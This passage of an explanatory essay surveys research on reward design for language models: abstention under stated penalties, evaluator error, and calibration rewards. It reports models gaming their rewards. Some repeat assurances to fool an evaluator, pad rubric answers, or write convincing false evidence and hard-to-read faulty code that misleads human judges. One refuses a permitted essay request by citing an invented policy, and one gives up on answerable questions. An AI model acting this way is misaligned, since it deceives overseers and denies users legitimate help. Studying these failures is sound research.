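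The argument about guessing is mathematically hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in real models comes from such scoring, because the paper by Kalai and colleagues relies on proofs and a survey of benchmarks and does not train models under different rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to learned reward models, which may reward confidence and detail over accuracy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" treats all errors as equally bad. Some errors also depend on facts outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones but means land lines.

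### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The proposal works only if models respond to the stated penalty, and tests have mostly found that they respond too little. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* gave three leading models from 2024 difficult multiple-choice science questions and told them how many points they would gain or lose. In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should have refused every question. They refused between 6% and 42%.

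The models could do the necessary arithmetic. When the experimenters replaced the science questions with a plain gamble, in which one of four boxes held a prize, refusals under the same scoring rose to between 93% and 99%. In a sample of 100 outputs for the gamble, 95 used expected values, compared with 4 of 100 for the science questions. It seems that the models could use this method but rarely applied it while they were also trying to solve a problem.

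Splitting the task into separate calls helped. The model first answered, then stated its confidence and finally decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 points for an error, the average score across six models on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question, which is still below the 0 that a model would score by refusing every question.

Later studies found similar behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states the penalty for an error. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether changing the penalty affects when models abstain rather than answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the abstention rate stayed nearly flat.

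Moon's experiments show that a high abstention rate can be misleading. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The increase came from offering the phrase, and the threshold had almost no effect. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

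Moon also tested whether the problem was the models' poor estimates of how reliable their answers were. He showed them a candidate answer with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the probability is 0.8, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037, so better estimates alone would not have fixed the problem.

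Larger models seem to do better. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always abstains, so the coach driver would have done better to ring the pharmacist every time than to follow such answers. Newer models may have improved on this.

Training can include the penalty directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* replaces the usual reward with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one, where λ corresponds to L. With λ at 9, an answer that has an 80% chance of being right earns −1.0 on average, the same as the value to the driver of acting on it. Different values of λ produced models suited to different levels of risk on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. But a model trained for one fixed penalty did better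 than a single model trained to adapt to several. For now, the reader and the driver might each need their own model, whereas Kalai and colleagues hope for a single model that serves both.

Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes". This is the same kind of verdict that RLME uses as a reward. He corrected the probabilities using labelled examples and released an answer only if its corrected probability exceeded the threshold, so raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers. When the labels came from the test questions, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. When he made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction at 0.75.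 One verdict could serve users with different thresholds, provided the probability is accurate for the questions they ask. Some rewards train models to state such probabilities accurately.

### Errors, checks and methods

Even an accurate probability of being correct leaves out several things that affect the value of an answer, including which kind of error the model makes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions from drivers about drowsiness and each gets ten wrong. The first chatbot's errors are all false warnings, so ten drivers ring a pharmacist unnecessarily and miss a gain of 1 each, a total loss of 10. The second chatbot's errors are all false reassurances, and ten drivers lose 9 each, a total of 90. Both chatbots are 90% accurate and earn the same correctness reward. Cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning that *UtilityBench* (2026) cites as a forerunner, minimises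 the expected loss from errors instead of their number.

An answer's value also depends on what the user already knows. If the person at home has taken the tablet many times without feeling sleepy, she will take it whether or not the chatbot says it is safe, so the answer has no value to her by the first of van Rooy's measures. She might benefit more from hearing about a rare interaction with another medicine, but a verdict on correctness would not rank that reply above one that only says the tablet is safe.

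An answer may be worth much more to a user who can check it than to one who must take it on trust. Suppose the chatbot's reply also gives the exact place in the leaflet where the driver can find the statement about drowsiness, and that looking it up takes 0.1 off his gain and always reveals an error. With an 80% chance that the reply is right, he has a 0.8 chance of gaining 1 and otherwise rings the pharmacist, so the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Without the pointer, it was worth 0 to him. The pointer doesn't make the original claim more likely to be correct, so an evaluator that judges only the claim would give no extra reward for including it.

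The method behind an answer matters only to some users. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked correct answers to hard science and mathematics questions for shortcuts such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. They classed 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers as shortcuts, depending on the frontier model. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

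In one case, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there, and found the right six. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the six primes, so the answer is enough for a person who only needs the factors. It is of little use to a student who wants to learn the method, or to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can handle problems where searching is impossible.

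The percentages are uncertain because another AI system identified the shortcuts. On 300 solutions that human experts also labelled, it found only 61% of the shortcuts the experts found. The researchers therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. However, their figures imply that the experts judged about a third of the solutions it flagged to be clean, so the rates could be too high for some models.

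Discouraging shortcuts can also reduce accuracy. With the strictest instruction against them, accuracy on a difficult set of mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. This is a reasonable tradeoff for someone who needs to rely on the derivation, but someone who can easily check answers mostly just gets fewer right ones.

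### How the wording of a question can reflect a use

A designer who knows little about individual users can still choose a question that suits a typical use. A mathematical result that van Rooy takes from the statistician David Blackwell shows that the best choice depends on that use. If the answer to one question always settles another, the first is at least as valuable for every decision, ignoring the effort and expense of asking. If neither settles the other, each is worth more than the other for some decision. Neither "Is the answer correct?" nor "Does the supplied text support the answer?" settles the other, since the text may fail to support a true answer or may support a false one.

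Rentschler and Roberts ran two experiments in which changing the question used to judge answers changed what the model could be used for. In the first, they trained models on school mathematics problems with the correct answer in the prompt. After training, they replaced that answer with a random one from the dataset. Models trained with RLVR, or with RLME on "Is the answer correct?", relied heavily on the supplied answer. In one problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer than that in its third. A model trained on correctness worked out the right total, 366. But the prompt gave the answer as 540, so the model changed the third month from 126 downloads to 300 to make the sum fit.

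The researchers trained another model on the question of whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one. This model was over 80% accurate when given a random answer. On the downloads problem, it answered 366 despite being given 540. Such a model would be more useful to a student who types "I think it's 540" and wants to know if that is right.

RLVR's failure here is a clear case of use mismatch. The answer key was never wrong during training, so copying the supplied number always earned the full reward. Supplying some wrong answers during training might also have prevented the failure without changing the question, because copying them would have lost reward under the correctness question. The experiment shows that a question about reasoning can protect against a situation missing from the training data, at least for a small model on school arithmetic.

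The second experiment dealt with answers based on a supplied text. The training data consisted of 200 examples from each of eight reading-comprehension datasets. One model was rewarded only for exactly matching the reference answer. Another also received an RLME reward based on whether the text supported the answer and whether the solution used only information from the text. The published prompts include a third question, on whether the answer matched a reference answer shown to the evaluator, so the RLME reward also relied on labels. The researchers then tested both models on FaithEval, a benchmark in which the passages contradict common knowledge and the correct answers follow the passages. The added reward raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4%, although neither model had trained on FaithEval.

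Average exact-match accuracy on the eight original datasets fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. About two thirds of that loss came from one dataset, DROP, where accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 24.2%. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic with figures from a passage. The evaluator may have tended to judge an answer unsupported when its number did not appear in the passage, but Rentschler and Roberts do not investigate the cause. On six of the other datasets, the change averaged about one point.

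The test sets were small, with 300 examples from FaithEval and 100 from each of the others. By a rough calculation, the FaithEval gain has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. The fall on DROP is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain differences of a few points on the other datasets.

Even if the gain is as large as it looks, only some users would want it. A proofreader who asks what a draft medicine leaflet says about drowsiness needs the model to report the draft exactly, including any misprints. A coach driver who asks the same question needs to know whether the tablet will make him sleepy, and an exact report of a misprint could be worse for him than no answer.

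## What happens when a model is trained hard against a verdict

A verdict that is a good guide to quality at the start of training can become a poor one later, because the generator keeps changing in whatever way raises its reward. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the true value of an answer and its reward the *proxy gap*:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

As before, r\* is the true value of answer y to prompt x, and r̃ is the reward used in training. A negative gap means the reward is higher than the answer's true value.

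### Two parts of the gap

The proxy gap can come from evaluator error or from use mismatch. To separate them, let q(x, y) be the reward that an answer would earn if the evaluator answered its question without error, and measure everything on the same scale. Then

Δ = (r\* − q) + (q − r̃)

The first bracket is the use mismatch and the second is the evaluator error. The table applies this to three replies to the coach driver, using invented values between 0 and 1. The reward is the plain probability that the evaluator answers yes to "Is the answer correct?"

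| Reply to the driver | True value r\* | Error-free verdict q | Reward r̃ | Use mismatch | Evaluator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and gives the place in the leaflet | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Correct, without the place | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Wrong, with firm assurances | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

Training on these rewards favours the wrong reply. A perfect evaluator would give rewards of 1, 1 and 0, so training would make the wrong reply less likely. But training would still not favour the first reply over the second, although the first is much more useful to the driver.

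Wang and colleagues explain why the gap tends to matter more as training goes on. At first, answers with high rewards are mostly good. Strong optimisation then moves the generator towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality can dominate the scores of these answers. An evaluator may also give the same reward to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, the generator will probably drift towards it.

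A trick can take a long time to appear and then spread quickly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a stock phrase that fools the evaluator. With groups of six answers per prompt, the phrase turns up in about one group in 167, so it affects few updates. But whenever it earns a high reward, it becomes more likely. Once one answer in ten contains it, it turns up in nearly half of all groups.

### The long run of RLME

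Rentschler and Roberts repeated their school mathematics experiment, in which Qwen3-4B-Base evaluates its own answers, and kept training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off. Accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some solutions contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and others repeated the final answer many times. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever they read in a questionnaire.

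This is clearly evaluator error, since the evaluator replied yes to wrong sums. Freezing the evaluator probably would not have prevented it, because accuracy also fell under two of the frozen evaluators in the earlier experiment.

Stopping the training early avoids the collapse, though Rentschler and Roberts note that the weakness remains. Choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers, because the reward doesn't show that a collapse is coming. Designers with no answer key have the most to gain from RLME, but they would not know when to stop.

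Next, they used four evaluators at once, hoping that a trick that worked on one would not work on the others. The four were the generator itself and frozen models from three other families (Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), and the reward was the average of their log probabilities. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the generator had found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

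This failure is discouraging because it implies that the four evaluators had weaknesses in common. With several evaluators, as with several questions, one very low probability greatly reduces the log reward, so a trick has to work on nearly all of the evaluators to earn a high reward. The researchers compare the result to polling a group of people, which reduces noise but does not remove a bias they share.

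### Showing the evaluator a few answers

Giving the evaluator a small number of known answers worked much better. For a fraction of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt before asking "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run when 10% of prompts had known answers, and declined slightly when only 1% did. The generator did not receive these answers when writing its solutions, so it had no obvious way to distinguish the prompts that had them.

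The researchers suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgement of correctness. The logarithm may also help explain why so few are enough. Suppose that when the evaluator doesn't have the answer, it assigns 0.9 to a correct solution and 0.99 to a wrong one full of assurances. The wrong solution then earns about 0.1 more in log reward. Suppose that when the evaluator does have the answer, it assigns 0.99 to the correct solution and 0.001 to the wrong one, which then earns 6.9 less. If 10% of prompts have known answers, the wrong solution loses 0.69 per prompt on average and gains only 0.09, so the correct solution earns far more. At 1%, the wrong solution loses 0.07 and gains 0.09, which is nearly even. These probabilities are invented and can't establish the cause, but they fit the stability at 10% and slight decline at 1%.

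It is unclear how well anchoring would work outside school arithmetic, where every answer is a single integer. In many fields, the problems with known answers are also the easier ones. A generator might learn to work through those problems properly and, on the others, rely on assurances that its answers are correct.

Even when anchoring works, it corrects only evaluator error. It makes the verdict on "Is the answer correct?" more accurate but doesn't change the question. RLVR amounts to anchoring every prompt, and the RLVR model in the earlier experiment still learned to justify whatever answer its prompt contained.

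### Judges that agree with a better judge

Choosing a judge that does well on tests may not avoid the problem, because much can depend on the judge's instructions. *NOVER* (2025) compares several rewards for training small models on WebInstruct, a set of general reasoning questions. When the reward came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judging answers under lenient instructions, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. The model had learned to give a rough idea of a solution instead of a precise answer.

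Stricter instructions stopped the fall in accuracy but brought it to only 21.6%, and a smaller model failed to train because so few of its answers earned a reward. With a verifier model built for the same dataset, the larger model reached 30.0%, but it had already scored 29.2% before training when asked to reason step by step. The trained model sometimes wrote only the first steps of a calculation and prompted the verifier to finish it. The verifier then solved the problem itself and gave the unfinished answer credit.

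Liu and colleagues tested more systematically whether a judge's accuracy predicts how well it works in training. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" judge, then used the small judges to train generators. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The small judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned from about 164,000 scored examples. Most of the judges that reasoned before scoring had also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The generators trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

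The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge before this training (100 is perfect agreement) with the result for the generators.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Result under the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no imitation of the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
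| 4 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High scores |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking, while one of the two with the lowest led to high scores. Agreement on a fixed set of answers measures how a judge handles what models already write, which is little guide to how it will handle the answers a generator finds after a thousand steps of searching for a higher score. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

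The reasoning judges also needed as many processors as the training itself. Judges that wrote about 980 word fragments of reasoning per verdict produced generators with higher gold-standard scores than judges that wrote 200 or 43.

But the high scores were misleading. The generators' gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. The researchers read over 100 outputs from one generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, the model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The gold-standard judge accepted the policy as real and gave the refusal a high score.

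The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to catch this, without success. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. On creative writing, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, between two leading models of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder prompts it scored only 39.1%, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2%, almost level with o3.

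So the gold-standard judge was not a reliable measure of true value either. The small judges may have picked up its weaknesses as well as its strengths by imitating its reasoning, in which case a generator that learned to fool a small judge would also fool the large one. A judge from a different company might have been harder to fool, although mixing model families did not protect RLME. A person who had asked for the essay would have noticed the problem immediately.

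### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for treating evaluator error and use mismatch separately, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Because only the judge differed, any disagreement pointed to an error by the training judge or, less often, by the panel.

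Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, weighted by their points, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge, so the problem was not limited to one model size.

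Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that the weak judge led to worse answers. The model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three main kinds, which were about equally common. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to advise the driver to check the leaflet and ring a pharmacist. A judge might give credit when the answer includes only one of the two, implies the advice but never states it, or just makes a general remark about driving safely. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that the errors come from the difficulty of checking such criteria, and not just from the quirks of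 one model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. As the two probabilities converge, the generator is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The measure could help a designer decide when to stop training, but it only shows that the generator is no longer moving closer to the rubric and would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

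The rubrics did turn out to be faulty. Even when the strong judge had supplied the training reward, frontier judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so an extra claim could gain points for mentioning something, but a false or irrelevant claim lost no points unless a criterion specifically covered it. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the judges without a rubric were rating overall quality, which is not the same as what a particular reader needs. Still, the result fits use mismatch, since a more accurate judge did not make up for what the rubric left out.

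To make rubrics harder to exploit, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step and scores all the answers to a prompt on those that remain. A fixed template then earns points less reliably. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds biases to a judge to study how they lead to exploits. In rubric-based training, exploits include flattery, self-praise and padding. Dropping criteria at random may discourage these habits, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

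### When people give the verdict

Human judges can fail in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge the results. In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward came from a model trained on human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. In the second task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

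Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the answers. The last two columns show how often people approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
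|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the judge's first test. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness alone does not explain their mistakes.

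Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer or for writing a program that passed all the tests. This time correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. This supports the view that errors in the original rewards had taught the models to mislead.

Yet overall approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, not on the explanation. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure". A reader who cannot tell that an answer is right may act as she would have without it, and then the answer has no value to her by van Rooy's first measure. This is use mismatch without evaluator error. On the programming task, the judges became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better, perhaps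 because anyone can run a program to see whether it works.

The models were small, and the judges worked under time limits. People with more time or expertise might have caught more errors. But many chatbot users also have only a few minutes and no answer key.

One response is to reward answers that are both correct and easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call ease of checking *legibility*. Their method repeatedly trains a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. It also trains a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier therefore keeps learning from new attempts to fool it, whereas the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments stayed fixed while the generator searched for their weaknesses.

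During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time limits also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the verifier. The reward therefore captured whether a reader in a hurry can check the answer, an aspect of use that the perfect correctness reward in the control run had missed.

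However, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Both provers learned to convince the verifier, and the helpful one wrote correct solutions because its reward also required them to be correct. That requirement depends on known answers. Without them, a reward for convincing the verifier could reinforce correct and incorrect solutions alike.

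## Rewards that also score stated confidence

If the chatbot states that its reply about the tablet has an 80% chance of being right, the reader can take the tablet and the coach driver can ring the pharmacist. The same reply serves both, but only if the 80% is accurate, and rewarding correctness alone does nothing to make it accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore add a score for the stated confidence to the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

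### Scoring a stated probability

A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

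r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns most by stating the true chance, and it then earns p² on average. An honest answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36.

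The table shows what happens when the chance is 80% and the model states something else.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |

RLCR does not stop the model from guessing. A guess at a stranger's birthday still earns slightly more than "I don't know" with a confidence of 0. But to earn that extra reward, the model has to state a confidence of about 0.3% next to the guess, and almost any user would then disregard the guess.

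### When a deliberate mistake pays

A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under RLCR this earns 0, which is never more than p², so it does not pay. Other combinations of correctness and confidence scores are less safe. Damani and colleagues prove a theorem about rewards of the form λc − S(q, c), where λ is the payment for a right answer and S is a penalty for the stated confidence. If S is a proper scoring rule, the best confidence to state for any answer is its true chance of being right. Among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right also earns the most, if and only if

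S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1

The left side is the penalty for stating p when the answer is right, minus the penalty for stating p when it is wrong. It is positive when p is low, because low confidence is further from the truth for a right answer than for a wrong one. The reward for being right has to offset this difference. With the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so RLCR's reward of 1 is just enough.

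The logarithmic score does not meet this condition. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The difference between them grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed reward for a right answer is large enough to offset it. If that reward is 1, an answer with an even chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence scores about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

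Damani and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws and predicted the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave that response nearly every time and had an accuracy of 0, while the one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4%. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate than RLCR.

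Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find the problem on real questions. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with several rewards, including one that doubled the Brier penalty but kept the reward for a correct answer at 1. If the model states its true chance p of being correct, its average reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The questions were about a set of paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The model trained with the doubled penalty answered 53.0% of the easy questions correctly, compared with 62.7% for a model trained on correctness alone, and 9.6% of the hard questions, compared with 21.0%. It had apparently given up mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong, and sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the normal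 Brier penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone.

Giving up below 50% would not hurt the coach driver, who would ignore such answers anyway, but it would hurt someone brainstorming shop names, who loses nothing by trying a bad one. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero, while the correctness-only model solved 39% to 53% of them, depending on difficulty. That model presumably solved some of them reliably, so giving up on all of them would hurt both kinds of user. On two other datasets, the doubled penalty made little difference. The theorem shows what a reward favours, but it doesn't predict whether a particular model will learn to exploit it.

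### What happened to accuracy and calibration

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems.

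The table gives the *expected calibration error*. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between a group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Perfect calibration gives 0. The last two columns are averages over other kinds of datasets, which the model had not trained on.

| Training data and method | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other kinds | Calibration error |
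|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the kind of question used in training, and it made the stated confidence much more accurate. The RLVR model stated at least 90% confidence for nearly every HotpotQA answer, but 63% of its answers were right. A coach driver who acted on answers like these, gaining 1 for each right answer and losing 9 for each wrong one, would lose 2.7 per answer on average.

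The comparison with RLVR is a little unfair, because RLVR doesn't train a model to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, close to RLCR's. On other kinds of question the errors were 0.24 and 0.33, higher than RLCR's. RLCR also needs only one model. But an error above 0.2 is high, as the researchers acknowledge. RLCR's improvement also depends on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

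A low calibration error does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. Suppose a model is right 62% of the time and states 62% for every answer. Its calibration error is 0, yet the reader would act on every answer and the driver on none, as they would if they knew only its overall accuracy. To be useful, the confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model achieved this to a limited extent. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for RLVR, which is no better than chance.

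Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLVR model to do this analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip it, its error rose to 0.09, but its outputs were less than half as long. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by using the confidence stated during the reasoning as well as in the final prediction.

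### An average over all thresholds

The squared error has a precise meaning for people who act on answers. A user with action threshold t gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) by acting on a wrong one. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − t doesn't change any of the user's decisions, and it makes the gain 1 − t and the loss t, which add up to 1 for every user. The gain and loss are 0.5 and 0.5 for the reader, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the driver.

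Suppose users have thresholds t spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each user acts if the stated confidence q is greater than their t.

- If the answer is right, the users with thresholds above q do not act, and each misses a gain of 1 − t. The average loss is ∫ (1 − t) dt from q to 1, which is (1 − q)²/2.
- If the answer is wrong, the users with thresholds below q act, and each loses t. The average loss is ∫ t dt from 0 to q, which is q²/2.

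Both results are half the Brier score. A model that minimises its squared error is therefore minimising the average loss of this imaginary crowd.

The reward for correctness reflects the gain available from a right answer. If everyone acted on that answer, the average gain would be ∫ (1 − t) dt from 0 to 1, which is one half. Subtracting the losses above gives an average gain of half of c − (q − c)², which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR is therefore use-sensitive in a limited sense, because it rewards an answer in proportion to the average gain it would bring to users who all follow the stated confidence.

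This is a special case of a general result. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives a method of comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple problems with two possible decisions. As the philosopher Levinstein explains the theorem, averaging the expected loss over the decisions someone might make with a probability produces a proper scoring rule. Giving each threshold t a weight w(t) before averaging produces other rules. The penalty is then ∫ (1 − t)w(t) dt from q to 1 for a right answer, and ∫ t·w(t) dt from 0 to q for a wrong one.

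Several familiar rewards then differ only in their weights, apart from a constant factor.

| Where the weight lies | Resulting reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| All at a threshold of 0 | 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in RLVR |
| All at a threshold of 0.9 | +1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining |
| Equal at every threshold | The Brier score, as in RLCR |
| 1/(t(1 − t)), so mostly near 0 and 1 | The logarithmic score |

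The theorem's condition means here that λ must be at least as large as the total gain, over all the weighted users, from acting on a right answer. Under the logarithmic weights, so much of the weight is near 0 that this total is infinite, so no value of λ is large enough.

### Choosing the weights

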